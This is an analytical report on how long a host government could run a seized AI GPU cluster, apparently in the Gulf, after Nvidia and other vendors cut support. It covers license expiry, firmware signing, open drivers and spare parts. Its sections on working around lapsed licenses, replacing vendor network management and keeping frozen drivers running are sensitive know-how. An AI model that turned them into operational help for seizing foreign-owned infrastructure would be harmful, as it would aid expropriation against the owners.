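# How long a seized AI cluster could run without vendor support, spare parts or software updates

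## What does a GPU cluster need from outside to keep running?

A GPU cluster is a large group of computers joined by a fast network. Each computer has several graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once, and the network lets thousands of GPUs work on one task. Companies use these clusters to make AI models and run them for customers. Most of the GPUs come from the American company Nvidia. Some of the largest planned clusters are in countries outside the United States where the state or a state-backed company provides land, power and money, while foreign firms provide the machines and often the people who run them.

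A government that seized an AI cluster on its own soil might lose the software, replacement parts, repairs and staff that foreign companies had been supplying. The cut-off is the moment after which vendors supply none of these, and the host state is the government that now controls the cluster. How long the cluster would keep working after the cut-off depends mostly on engineering and logistics. How much of it still works can in principle be measured by its operability, the share of its original computing capacity that still does useful work at a given time. We assume throughout that nobody deliberately disables the chips remotely.

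### From the chip to the building

Nvidia designs the GPU and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes it. The finished package also holds several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sit beside the processor and feed it data. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks. Unlike a memory stick in a desktop computer, a failed HBM stack cannot be replaced on its own, because it shares a package with the processor, so a technician has to replace the whole GPU module.

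Eight GPUs usually share a server. Nvidia sells the eight together on one board, and firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the rest of the server, including ordinary processors, fans, power supplies and network cards. The GPUs in a server exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's own connection, which is much faster than the network between servers. A newer design, the NVL72, uses NVLink to connect 72 GPUs in one liquid-cooled rack, so the rack behaves much like one large server.

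The cluster network connects servers or racks. Many AI clusters use InfiniBand, a high-speed network that comes mostly from Nvidia. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, plans to link about 6,000 GPUs this way, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026). The main alternative is Ethernet, which Humain also uses. The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) describes a working installation in which Cisco equipment connects GPUs from AMD, Nvidia's rival. On longer links in either kind of network, an optical transceiver at each end of the fiber turns electrical signals into light and back. Storage systems hold the training data and saved models, and they often come from another company. Aleria, an Abu Dhabi firm, runs a cluster with Nvidia computers and storage from the American supplier DDN, according to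 Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's Aleria to deploy sovereign AI* (2026).

Then there is the building, with its transformers, backup generators, chillers and pumps. Hospitals, factories and power stations use much the same equipment, and many manufacturers sell it, so a host state would probably find this the easiest layer to keep going. (Liquid cooling inside the racks is a more specialized matter.)

The lowest layer of a cluster's software is firmware, the low-level code that runs on the GPU, the switch or the server board itself. Much of it is signed, meaning the hardware runs it only if it carries the vendor's cryptographic signature. The next layer is the driver, which lets the server's operating system use the GPU. CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, runs on top of the driver, and most AI software for Nvidia GPUs depends on it. Management software assigns jobs to servers, configures the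 network and checks for errors. Some of this management software is open source, and some comes under licenses that expire.

### What vendors do after the sale

A GPU cluster relies on vendors to replace failed parts. When a GPU fails permanently, the operator sends diagnostic logs to the server maker or Nvidia. Once the vendor accepts that the part is faulty, it ships a replacement, which a technician installs, and the failed part is sent back. Operators do not normally repair GPU modules in the data hall. This arrangement lets a site keep few spares and depend on the vendor's stock, which it can no longer use once vendor support is cut off.

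If outside supplies stopped, a seized cluster would depend heavily on equipment stocked on site beforehand. The builders of an AI campus in Abu Dhabi faced a milder version of this problem in 2026, when Iranian attacks disrupted shipping and construction across the Gulf. Greg Jasmin, an executive at the data center company Khazna, said that work continued because hundreds of pieces of equipment were already in storage on site, according to Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026). This is a company's account of its own performance, and the stock was for construction rather than repair.

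Vendor support also includes fixes to software and firmware. Because a vendor receives fault reports from many customers, it can recognize and fix a defect that a single site would mistake for random failure. An isolated operator lacks those reports and, for most firmware, the source code and signing key. The software and firmware it already has do not degrade, but they keep the defects they had at the cut-off, including security holes that people elsewhere discover later.

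Finally, vendors provide engineers, who help bring a new cluster into service and handle faults that the local staff cannot explain, sometimes on site and often over a remote connection. Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, head of cyber security for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), assumed such connections exist when he said in November 2026 that protection of data centers must extend to "every vendor with remote access to its systems" (Khaleej Times, *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach*, 2026).

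None of this stops a healthy machine on the evening of the cut-off. The machines keep running, and faults begin to accumulate.

### The clusters in the Gulf

The nearest real setting is the Gulf. On November 19, 2025 the US government approved exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to Humain and to G42, an Emirati AI company under the control of the UAE's national security adviser. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* doesn't make clear whether that figure is per company or combined, but Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, reported for Bloomberg that it is per company, for a total of up to 70,000. Only a "first batch" of unstated size had reached G42 by July 2026, when Washington lifted its restrictions on such exports to the UAE, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws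 Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). G42's main project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that forms the first phase of a planned 5-gigawatt campus. In December 2025 its backers expected the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 (The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025)). In late October 2026 that capacity was still only "expected" within the year, and The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called its progress unclear. Nobody has published a count of GPUs running there. The firmest figure for the country is older. Microsoft (2025) reported having the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in place and licenses for 60,400 more. The number of physical GPUs is smaller, because Microsoft's chips are mostly newer and faster than the A100, which dates from 2020.

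Saudi Arabia did not get the July exemption. Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, received at least some Blackwell chips in December 2025, and its AMD systems were in production by the end of August 2026. Its current plan with Nvidia covers about 27,000 GPUs. About 6,000, in eight-GPU B300 servers, were to start arriving in the last quarter of 2026. The other 21,000, from the next generation, Vera Rubin, are to follow from mid-2027, mostly for an unnamed American client, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). The division of operating roles differs between deals. *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) compares the publicly known terms of the contracts, and Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* names the operators of the Abu Dhabi cluster. The table lists the main cases.

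| Site | State of the computers | Who owns it | Who operates the computers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | First 200 MW due in 2026 | G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | Chavez; Converge Digest |
| Microsoft cloud in the UAE | Running | G42 owns the data centers in the partnership | Microsoft | Chavez; Microsoft |
| Humain's own clusters | Partly running | Humain | Humain | Chavez; The National |
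| Amazon–Humain "AI Zone" | Planned | Not public | Amazon Web Services | Chavez |
| Oxagon campus, Saudi Arabia | From late 2027 | DataVolt, a data center developer | Nebius, a Dutch cloud company, for up to 50 MW | EnterpriseAM; Arab News |

In several of these cases a company close to the host state already owns the building, so a takeover would change control more than ownership. At Stargate UAE it would mean removing OpenAI and Oracle. Power and cooling might be barely affected, because Khazna, a G42 company, has its own operations team of more than 230 people for its data centers. The foreign operator is more likely to have the knowledge of the computers themselves. Microsoft counted nearly 100 engineers among its almost 1,000 staff in the UAE, though some of those develop products and do not look after servers. Humain's own clusters have no foreign operator to expel, but Humain could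 still lose Nvidia's and AMD's support in a dispute with Washington.

The foreign-operated share may grow. Chavez reports that a preliminary 2025 agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 GPUs a year, with American firms deploying 400,000 of them and G42 the rest. Emirati officials have also reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company with mostly American investors. If that happens, the clusters that Emiratis now own would also have foreign owners.

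### A reference cluster of 32,000 GPUs

From here on, the example is a cluster of 32,000 Nvidia GPUs, slightly fewer than Washington approved for each of the two companies. The GPUs could be housed in 4,000 servers of eight, like those in Humain's next order, or in about 444 racks of 72, the usual housing for the GB300 chips in the export approvals. The choice affects repairs because many more GPUs depend on shared equipment in the 72-GPU racks.

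The reference cluster needs roughly 75 to 90 megawatts of power. Humain's order works out at 14 megawatts for 6,000 GPUs, or 2.3 kilowatts per GPU including its share of supporting equipment. Just Security's estimate that 35,000 chips fill a 100-megawatt data center gives 2.9 kilowatts. Middle East Institute analysts put a gigawatt at roughly 500,000 chips, or 2 kilowatts each. Chavez expects the full gigawatt of Stargate UAE to support about 100,000 chips, but that would mean an implausible 10 kilowatts each, and the number fits the project's first 200 megawatts much better. The reference cluster would fit inside one of the two 100-megawatt buildings that Khazna has put up for Stargate UAE.

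How much a broken part disrupts a cluster depends on what the cluster is used for. In training, which is how a model is made, each GPU usually works on its own slice of the data and computes how the model's internal numbers should change. The GPUs then combine their results over the network, and none of them can begin the next step until this is done. A single GPU that drops out therefore halts the whole job. The operator replaces the faulty server with a spare, reloads the last saved state (a checkpoint) and repeats the work done since it was saved.

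A job stops more often when it runs on more servers. If each server causes an interruption every M hours on average, and faults strike independently, a job on N servers stops about every M/N hours. For illustration, suppose each server causes one interruption in three years, or about 26,000 hours. A job on all 4,000 servers would then stop every six and a half hours, and a job on 500 servers about every two days. Many interruptions are passing errors that a restart clears. But each permanent failure uses up a spare, and once the spares are gone, the operator has to restart the job on fewer machines. Training can continue, but more slowly, and the largest models may no longer be practical.

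Inference, or running a finished model to answer requests, tolerates hardware failures much better than training does. A model of moderate size fits in one eight-GPU server, so the cluster can hold thousands of independent copies, and software sends each request to a working copy. Losing one server of 4,000 removes 0.025 percent of capacity, and users may not notice. Very large models are spread over several servers or a whole rack, so one server's failure stops the whole group.

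The capacity a cluster loses when GPUs fail depends heavily on how many GPUs have to work together as a group. Suppose 2 percent of a cluster's GPUs are dead, scattered at random, and nobody has moved any parts. The chance that all the GPUs in a group of g still work is 0.98 to the power g, which is 85 percent for groups of eight and 23 percent for groups of 72. For work that needs complete groups, a cluster with groups of eight loses about a seventh of its capacity, while one with groups of 72 loses more than three quarters. The operator can still give smaller jobs to a rack with 71 working GPUs. Any figure for operability has to specify the work in question, and the figure for inference on small groups will nearly always be higher than the figure for work that needs large ones.

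### Expiry, wear and newer chips

After the cut-off, the host state's cluster degrades in separate ways and at very different speeds. Software licenses expire on dates set by contract, which can disable a function overnight even when the hardware still works. GPUs, power supplies and transceivers wear out and fail one at a time. Engineers can estimate the failure rate across thousands of units, but not when a particular unit will fail, and the losses build up over months and years.

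As rivals keep buying newer hardware, a seized cluster's remaining capacity falls further behind theirs. This doesn't affect operability, which compares the cluster only with its own past. Humain's orders give an idea of the pace, with Blackwell servers due from the last quarter of 2026 and Vera Rubin systems from the middle of 2027. A cluster seized between those two deliveries could be in perfect repair and still be a generation behind within a year.

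## Which software licenses would stop working, and when?

Some of Nvidia's data-center software checks for a valid license and switches off functions when it doesn't find one. Other programs contractually require a paid subscription but run just as well without it, and a growing share of the software is free. A government that had just seized a cluster would probably not worry about breaching a contract, so its main concern would be the programs that check for a license.

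If Nvidia's software runs directly on the servers, without virtual machines, expired licenses would probably not stop any computation under the rules Nvidia has published. The host state would lose tools for managing and monitoring the cluster, mostly months or years after the cut-off. But a cluster that shares its GPUs through Nvidia's vGPU software could lose nearly all its computing power after a week.

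| Software | What it does | How Nvidia restricts it | What a lapse takes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver and CUDA | Let programs use the GPU | Free on servers without virtual machines | Nothing |
| AI Enterprise | Package of AI software with support | Contract, plus subscriber-only downloads | Support and new downloads |
| vGPU for Compute | Shares GPUs among virtual machines | Software check | Computation |
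| Base Command Manager | Installs and manages servers | License with an end date | Probably management |
| Run:ai | Schedules jobs | Free | Nothing, if the site runs its own copy |
| Mission Control | Bundle of management tools | Depends on the component | Management and monitoring |
| UFM | Manages the InfiniBand network | Software check | Management and monitoring |
| NMX-M | Manages NVLink in 72-GPU racks | Software check | Management and monitoring |

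### Bare-metal servers

On a bare-metal server, where the operating system runs directly on the hardware, the Nvidia driver runs ordinary CUDA programs without a license, according to *NVAIE*, a guide from Rafay, which sells software for managing GPU clusters. Nvidia's documentation supports this. Nvidia requires a license server (a program that hands out licenses over the network) only for vGPU, and says that AI Enterprise otherwise "runs with or without a valid license server connection".

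A restriction that exists only in the contract has no technical effect. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide*, which covers related graphics products, a machine under such a restriction never requests a license, and Nvidia's status command still reports the product as licensed. So it matters little whether the cluster's owner ever bought AI Enterprise. Rafay reports that some older H100 and H200 cards come with a five-year subscription to it, while buyers of the Blackwell B200 and B300 systems pay for it separately. The GPUs would run at the same speed after the subscription ended.

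The host state would, however, lose access to NGC, Nvidia's online software registry, on the day of the cut-off. Some files there are open to anyone with a free account. Others are open only to subscribers, including *runai-airgapp-package*, a 7-gigabyte package for installing Run:ai on a cluster with no internet connection.

Software already on the servers would keep working, but many clusters don't keep their own copy of everything they use. They run programs in containers, which package a program with the libraries it needs, and each server downloads the containers it lacks. If a technician reinstalled a server after the cut-off, it might be unable to download a container that thousands of other servers were still running. The host state could avoid this by copying the containers from working servers into its own registry, preferably in the first days. It could still get open-source AI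 software elsewhere, but it would have no regular source of new Nvidia drivers or signed firmware.

### Virtual machines

Cloud companies keep customers apart with virtual machines, which are simulated computers that run on real servers. There are two common ways to give a virtual machine access to a GPU. With passthrough, it gets the whole physical GPU, and Rafay reports that the licensing rules are the same as on bare metal. With vGPU, Nvidia's software can divide a GPU among up to 16 virtual machines, and this software does check for licenses.

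*Licensing*, a page of NVIDIA's AI Enterprise documentation, gives two deadlines. A virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes. One that has a license but loses contact with the license server has seven days, although a site with its own license server can change that period. After the deadline, computing performance falls to an idle level until the machine gets a valid license, when it recovers immediately. An older release, vGPU 16, slowed CUDA programs after 20 minutes and stopped them after 24 hours.

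A virtual machine returns its license when it shuts down and requests one again when it starts. If it restarted on the third day after losing contact with the license server, it would probably have 20 minutes left instead of four days. The host state would have to leave its virtual machines running to get the full week.

The permanent fix is to reinstall the servers as bare metal or switch them to passthrough, which requires no new hardware or Nvidia license. Converting all 4,000 servers of the reference cluster in seven days would require converting about 570 a day, which is realistic only with automated installation and people who know how to use it. If the work took a month, the cluster would lose computing time during that month but no capacity afterward.

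The reference cluster may never have this problem. Rafay reports that vGPU does not support the GB200, the predecessor of the GB300 chips in the 72-GPU racks. The eight-GPU servers could use vGPU, but an operator whose customers rent whole servers has little need for it. Passthrough would be enough, though on Nvidia's eight-GPU boards it works only if one virtual machine gets the entire board. vGPU is more useful where many people each need part of a GPU.

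Such sites have a free alternative. NVIDIA's *How to Run Isolated Tenant Kubernetes Clusters on Shared GPU Infrastructure* describes how three teams can share one GPU using two open-source tools, KAI Scheduler and vCluster. NVIDIA recommends this setup for teams that trust one another. Groups that don't should have separate servers, so a government could share GPUs this way more easily among its own agencies than among rival companies.

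### Where the license server stands

A vGPU cluster could last a week or almost three years, depending on who hosts its license server. Nvidia hosts the Cloud License Service, which virtual machines contact over the internet. The customer hosts the Delegated License Service in its own data center. This program needs only 8 gigabytes of memory and 15 gigabytes of disk space, and it has no connection to Nvidia. An administrator downloads a file of licenses from Nvidia's website and loads it by hand.

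If a cluster used Nvidia's hosted service, the seven days would start as soon as Nvidia stopped responding. A local license server would keep working after the cut-off, and an operator can run up to nine copies so that one broken computer doesn't interrupt licensing. The host state would need the administrator password, which the departing staff might hold.

A local license server would work only until its license file expires. Under Nvidia's current rules, introduced with version 3.4 of its license system, that happens three years after the file is downloaded. A file that was six months old at the cut-off would last another 30 months, and one that was 32 months old would last four. Running an older license server would not help with recent software, because virtual machines with vGPU 18 or later, or AI Enterprise 6.0 or later, cannot get licenses from it, according to Nvidia's release notes.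 Setting back the clock on only the virtual machine or the license server would not work either, because license requests fail when the two clocks differ by more than 10 minutes, according to Nvidia.

Other dates matter less. Each virtual machine uses a small file, the configuration token, to find its license server, and Nvidia makes these tokens valid for 12 years. Nvidia says updates to the local license server require an active support subscription, so the host state would have to keep the version it had. On networks with no outside connection, a site can instead store a license file on each virtual machine and do without a license server, but it has to get those files from Nvidia before the cut-off.

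### Managing servers and scheduling jobs

The cluster's operators would still have to install operating systems on 4,000 servers, detect which ones have failed and assign work to the rest. Nvidia's tool for the first two tasks is Base Command Manager. Organizations can use it internally for free on any number of servers, provided each has at most eight accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), and the reference cluster would meet that condition. Paid licenses include support. The free license lasts one year, and the user has to ask Nvidia to renew it.

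Nvidia's licensing page gives no details of what stops when a Base Command Manager license expires. Jobs already running would probably continue, because each server has its own operating system and the GPU driver does not depend on Base Command Manager. Operators would more likely lose the ability to install, monitor and change servers from one place.

In November 2026, Nvidia released a free replacement consisting of two open-source projects, NVKE and NVKR. NVKE prepares new servers, upgrades clusters and replaces failed machines, and operators use NVKR to build the software that NVKE installs, according to TechTarget's *Nvidia opens NVKE and NVKR to manage Kubernetes on GPU infrastructure*. Both work with Kubernetes, a widely used open-source system for running containers across many servers. Nvidia presents them as a reference design for others to build on. Moving a large cluster to them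 would take substantial work, and the host state might have to start just after losing the engineers best able to do it.

Job scheduling is easier to replace. Run:ai divides GPUs among teams and sets the order in which their jobs run. Nvidia made the Run:ai scheduler open source in 2025 and the entire platform in October 2026, under a license that lets anyone use and change the code, as IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA apre Run:ai, la piattaforma GPU diventa open source* reported. A paid version adds support. Nvidia also offers Run:ai as a service that it hosts and manages. A site that relied on this service would lose it at the cut-off and have to install its own copy.

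The older alternative is Slurm, an open-source scheduler used on more than 65 percent of the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nvidia's *Running Large-Scale GPU Workloads on Kubernetes with Slurm* reports that the company uses it on clusters with more than 8,000 GPUs, a quarter of the reference cluster's size. Nvidia now owns SchedMD, which develops Slurm's Kubernetes tools, but it could not take back copies of open-source code that the host state already had.

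Mission Control combines Base Command Manager, Run:ai and UFM with enterprise support and other tools, including some that manage power use and restart work automatically after faults. Each part would probably lapse under its own rules. Automatic recovery may be the hardest part to replace well, though Nvidia has published NVSentinel, an open-source system for dealing with GPU faults, which is covered in Help Net Security's *NVIDIA puts GPU orchestration in community hands* (2026). Nvidia has also handed the software that allocates GPUs within Kubernetes to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts Kubernetes. That software also supports the NVLink connections between servers in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. The GPU Operator and the Container Toolkit, two more basic tools for running Nvidia GPUs in containers, were already open source, according to CNCF's *The future of AI is community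 driven and open* (2026).

### Would InfiniBand traffic continue?

UFM is Nvidia's management software for InfiniBand networks. Customers subscribe for one, three or five years. UFM displays warnings during the last two months of the subscription, then keeps working for two months after it ends while showing a critical alarm. It then enters what Nvidia calls limited mode, which blocks the web interface and the programming interfaces that let other programs send UFM commands or collect its data. Staff would lose their usual view of the network, and automated repair or scheduling systems that depended on UFM would lose its data.

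The larger risk is that the network itself would stop. Every InfiniBand network needs a subnet manager, a program that finds the connected devices, gives them addresses and works out the routes between them. UFM contains one, based on the open-source program OpenSM. Nvidia does not mention the subnet manager in its description of limited mode. A user named Poshan asked whether it would stop when the UFM license expired, in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Comparing SM (Subnet Manager) features on MQM8700 IB Switch and on UFM*, but the thread closed without an answer.

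Traffic would probably continue in UFM's limited mode, which Nvidia describes as affecting only the interfaces. Even if the subnet manager did stop, the switches store their routes and could keep forwarding data between servers that were already connected. But a restarted server or replaced cable could not rejoin the network until some subnet manager was running, and on a cluster of 4,000 servers, restarts and cable replacements would be frequent. This reasoning is based on how InfiniBand works in general, and a test of UFM in limited mode could prove it wrong.

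In any case, the host state could fall back on OpenSM for free. According to a reply to Poshan's question, a subnet manager can run on a managed switch or an ordinary server as well as in UFM, and OpenSM on a server needs no additional license. Nvidia says UFM also has a monitoring mode for networks where the subnet manager runs elsewhere. In *Questions about IS5031 IB switch licenses and cards*, the buyer of a used switch could not start its built-in subnet manager because it had no license, so they ran OpenSM on one of the attached servers and successfully tested 18 ports. That switch was much older, however, and had only two servers attached.

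The main doubt about OpenSM is whether it can manage a cluster this large. According to the forum reply, the server version was meant for clusters of up to a few hundred machines. The reference cluster has 4,000, and perhaps 32,000 network connections if each GPU has its own. UFM itself uses OpenSM on large networks, so the program can evidently handle them in some form, but setting it up well at that size would require an InfiniBand specialist. It would be wise to test the replacement early, while UFM still worked, because Nvidia ties the UFM license for a pair of backup servers to those machines' hardware addresses. A broken UFM server could therefore cause a licensing problem long before the subscription ended. Clusters that use Ethernet do not need a subnet manager, so they would not have this problem.

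### The NVLink manager

Nvidia's NMX Manager (NMX-M) is similar management software for NVLink, the internal network of the 72-GPU racks. It starts with a 60-day evaluation license, which the customer can replace with a subscription or a permanent license. When the license expires, NMX-M blocks its programming interface until someone installs a new license. Nvidia's *NMX Manager (NMX-M) Documentation* describes daily alerts that begin 60 days before expiry but mentions no equivalent of UFM's two extra months.

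Nvidia lists no effect of license expiry on NVLink traffic, so the GPUs in a rack would probably continue to exchange data. The operator would lose a central source of information about the NVLink network. Open-source tools such as Prometheus can still collect readings from the GPUs, but they may not replace everything NMX-M reports about the switches between them. An operator with a permanent license would not face this loss.

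### From day 0 to year 3

The actual dates depend on when the owner bought each license. For illustration, suppose the reference cluster opened six months before the cut-off. On opening day the owner bought three-year subscriptions to UFM and NMX-M and took a one-year license for Base Command Manager. vGPU is relevant only to the version with eight-GPU servers. If that version used vGPU with a local license server, the owner also downloaded the license file on opening day. The table assumes an InfiniBand network and leaves out licenses from other companies, such as those for storage.

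| Time after the cut-off | Bare-metal servers | Virtual machines that use vGPU |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Computation continues. The host state loses NGC, updates and any Nvidia-hosted Run:ai service. | The same losses. A virtual machine that restarts and cannot reach a license server has 20 minutes at full capability. |
| Day 7 | No change. | With Nvidia's hosted license service, computation falls to an idle level. With a local license server, no change. |
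| Month 6 | The Base Command Manager license ends, which probably affects server management. | The same. |
| Month 30 | The UFM subscription ends, but UFM still works. In 72-GPU racks, NMX-M's programming interface stops. | UFM as on bare metal. The local license file expires, and computation falls to an idle level once any grace period ends. |
| Month 32 | UFM's interfaces stop. InfiniBand traffic probably continues. | The same. |
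| Year 3 | Computation continues, with free tools for management. | Only servers that the host state has moved to bare metal or passthrough still compute at full speed. |

If the owner had bought only one year of UFM, its interfaces would stop working in month 8. A five-year subscription would keep them working until month 56. On the bare-metal cluster, the subscription length affects how soon the staff need a substitute for UFM, but probably has little effect on how much the GPUs can compute. On a vGPU cluster with Nvidia-hosted licenses, the staff would have one urgent task, converting the servers in the first week.

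## Could the host run on frozen firmware and drivers, or replace them?

A seized cluster could probably run for years on the firmware and drivers it had at the cut-off. Nvidia's GPUs accept only firmware signed by Nvidia, but they check the signature themselves, without contacting the company. The same check would stop the host state from replacing the firmware with its own. The host state could rewrite one half of the driver, because Nvidia publishes that half's source code, but it would still need Nvidia's firmware files and, for most AI work, the closed-source CUDA libraries.

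The host state could therefore keep the old software or try to get newer versions without Nvidia's cooperation. The old software would cause few problems in the first year and more later. Newer versions may be fairly easy to get, since Nvidia offers its data-center drivers on a public website.

### How a GPU checks its firmware

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs and those of the previous generation, Hopper (the H100 and H200), start in the same way, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*:

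1. When the GPU receives power, a small processor inside it, the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), runs code from read-only memory. Nobody can change this code once the chip exists, and that includes Nvidia.
2. The driver on the server waits for the FSP to finish its own start-up.
3. The driver sends the FSP a message with the location of the next piece of firmware, the FMC, in the server's memory. The message also contains a hash (a short fingerprint of the file), a public key and a signature.
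4. The FSP checks the signature. If it is valid, the FSP starts the FMC.
5. The FMC checks and loads GSP-RM, the GPU's system firmware. GSP-RM runs on another processor inside the GPU, the GPU System Processor (GSP), and manages the hardware for the driver.

Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, and changing a single byte of the file invalidates it. The public key arrives in the same message as the firmware, so the FSP must have some way to recognize Nvidia's key, or anyone could sign firmware with their own. The kernel documentation doesn't explain this step, but presumably the FSP compares the key with a value fixed in the chip. The signatures use 3,072-bit RSA keys, and no known method can work out such a private key from the public one. To run its own firmware, the host state would have to exploit a mistake in Nvidia's design or use a stolen key.

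The documented sequence does not depend on the date, the owner of the GPU or a connection to Nvidia, so a firmware file that works on the day before the cut-off should still work five years later. This is an inference from the published design, supported by the fact that Nvidia also supplies software for clusters with no internet connection, which have to restart too. The firmware files are small and come with the driver, so the host state could guard against losing them by keeping a few backup copies.

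The host state could also change some settings without new firmware. Through the FSP, software can turn memory error correction on or off, reconfigure NVLink and turn on vGPU mode. The state could not change how GSP-RM itself works.

GPUs of the Ampere generation, such as the A100, take more steps to start. Part of their signed start-up code is in the card's VBIOS memory chip, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*. These GPUs also reject unsigned code, so the result is the same for the host state.

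### What the host state could rewrite

Nvidia's driver has two parts. The kernel modules run inside Linux and connect it to the GPU. The user-mode part, which includes the CUDA driver, runs alongside ordinary programs. Nvidia published the source code of the kernel modules in 2022 but distributes the user-mode part only as compiled files.

| Part | What it does | What the host state could do with it |
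|---|---|---|
| FSP start-up code | Checks the first firmware file | Nothing |
| FMC and GSP-RM | Start and manage the GPU | Reuse Nvidia's files unchanged |
| Kernel modules | Connect Linux to the GPU | Change and rebuild them |
| CUDA driver, libraries and compiler | Let programs compute on the GPU | Reuse Nvidia's files unchanged |
| AI frameworks such as PyTorch | Build and run models | Change and rebuild them |

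Blackwell GPUs require NVIDIA's open kernel modules, so the staff of a seized Blackwell cluster would already be running code that they could read, change and rebuild. They could adapt it to newer versions of Linux or use it to trace a fault.

But Nvidia has moved much of the driver's former work into its closed GSP-RM firmware, as Corbet (2023) reported from a talk by Dave Airlie, who maintains the graphics part of Linux. An open driver now starts GSP-RM and sends it commands, and GSP-RM manages most of the hardware. Any open driver needs Nvidia's signed firmware files, because the FSP would reject a substitute and the driver lacks the code to manage the GPU alone.

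Developers outside Nvidia get GSP-RM by extracting it from Nvidia's driver package, according to Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. The commands GSP-RM accepts can change between versions, so developers have to write an open driver for a particular firmware version.

### The open drivers

Nouveau is an open driver that volunteers and Linux companies built largely by studying how Nvidia's hardware behaves. It already supports Hopper and Blackwell using GSP-RM, according to LinuxBot's *NVIDIA Hopper & Blackwell GPU Support Moves Closer For Open-Source Nova Driver*, a summary of a Phoronix article. But it can be fragile. A change to Linux 6.19 made computers with Blackwell graphics cards freeze at start-up until Airlie corrected it, according to Phoronix's *Linux 6.19-rc5 To Fix Broken Nouveau Driver With Newer NVIDIA GPUs*.

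Nouveau's developers also had help from Nvidia. Airlie, who works for Red Hat, said he added Blackwell support to NVK, an open driver for the Vulkan graphics interface, using information that Nvidia gave Red Hat under a non-disclosure agreement (Phoronix's *NVIDIA Has Been Supplying NDA'ed Docs To Red Hat*). The host state could use the finished code, which is public, but it would not have such documents to help it solve new problems.

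Nova is the planned successor to Nouveau, and developers at Nvidia and Red Hat are writing much of it. Its support for the relevant GPUs is very new. Hubbard (2026, *gpu*) tested it on a Blackwell workstation card in March 2026. At the end of May, the shared version's start-up code for Hopper and Blackwell was still a placeholder (Courbot 2026, *gpu*). Days later, Nova's maintainers submitted working start-up code for Linux 7.2 (Larabel 2026, *NVIDIA's Nova Driver Continues Being Built Up In Linux 7.2*).

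By October 2026 Nova could start GSP-RM on every GPU generation from Turing (2018) to Blackwell and perform some basic functions, according to IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux*. It could not yet run CUDA programs. Nova also uses different interfaces from Nvidia's current driver, so someone would have to adapt CUDA to it, and only Nvidia has CUDA's source code. If Nvidia did this work, the host state would still need to obtain the new version of CUDA.

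Another project, nvdriver, already runs Nvidia's unmodified CUDA libraries. It replaces only the kernel half of the driver and still needs the firmware and user-mode files from Nvidia's package, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. Its developers, who used AI to help write it, tested it on a server with eight V100 GPUs, according to Cybernews' *Developer reverse-engineers Nvidia driver, unlocks more performance by removing artificial software locks*. The V100 dates from 2017, before Nvidia introduced the GSP, so the test is weak evidence that nvdriver would work on Blackwell. A Blackwell cluster wouldn't need it anyway, because Nvidia's kernel modules for Blackwell are already open.

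CUDA would be much harder to replace, because a full substitute would need libraries as fast as Nvidia's across thousands of GPUs working together. The host state would do better to protect its copies of CUDA than to write a replacement.

### Bugs and security flaws after the cut-off

A frozen cluster would miss the bug and security fixes that Nvidia normally releases every quarter, and sometimes more often, for its supported drivers. The release notes for the R580 driver branch (a series of releases that share a version number) reached their sixth edition in February 2026 and their tenth in June, according to NVIDIA (2026) and a later edition of the notes. A cluster cut off soon after it opened would probably suffer most, because engineers find many defects only after thousands of customers start using a new generation.

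The February release shows which fixes the host state might manage itself. A component on the GPU had been sending lifetime data to the FSP every 20 milliseconds, and Nvidia reduced this to once an hour with a short-term fix in the driver. The host state's programmers might be able to make a similar change in the open kernel modules. Nvidia also described a long-term fix in firmware, which only it could make and sign.

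Staff can also avoid some bugs without fixing them. If servers hung after two months of continuous use, for example, restarting each one every month would prevent it. Other bugs would limit what the cluster could do. In the Nvidia forum thread *Xid 62 GSP Watchdog Timeout on RTX 5080 during high-context LLM inference*, a user reported that a consumer Blackwell GPU crashed on very long inputs when it ran language models that predict several words or word fragments at once. Other kinds of model ran normally. The user suspected a fault in GSP-RM. One report about a consumer card is weak evidence, but if the user was right, an operator without Nvidia's help would have to shorten the inputs or avoid those models.

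Security flaws are different because outsiders learn about them. When Nvidia fixes a flaw, it usually publishes a notice, and anyone can then look for systems that still have it. In July 2025 Nvidia released a driver version that fixed two flaws, CVE-2025-23279 and CVE-2025-23286. Debian, a widely used version of Linux, didn't prepare the fix for one of its releases until December, according to Debian's *nvidia open gpu kernel modules 535.261.03 1.debdiff*. Even organizations with full access to Nvidia's software can take months to fix a known flaw. A frozen cluster would remain vulnerable indefinitely unless its staff found another remedy.

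The host state could patch flaws in the kernel modules itself. NVIDIA publishes new source code with each driver release, so a programmer could find the correction and copy it into the older version on the cluster. This wouldn't work for CUDA or GSP-RM. The host state could also disconnect the cluster from the internet and admit only trusted users, which would protect it more than any single fix. A government laboratory could accept those limits more easily than a company renting GPUs to the public.

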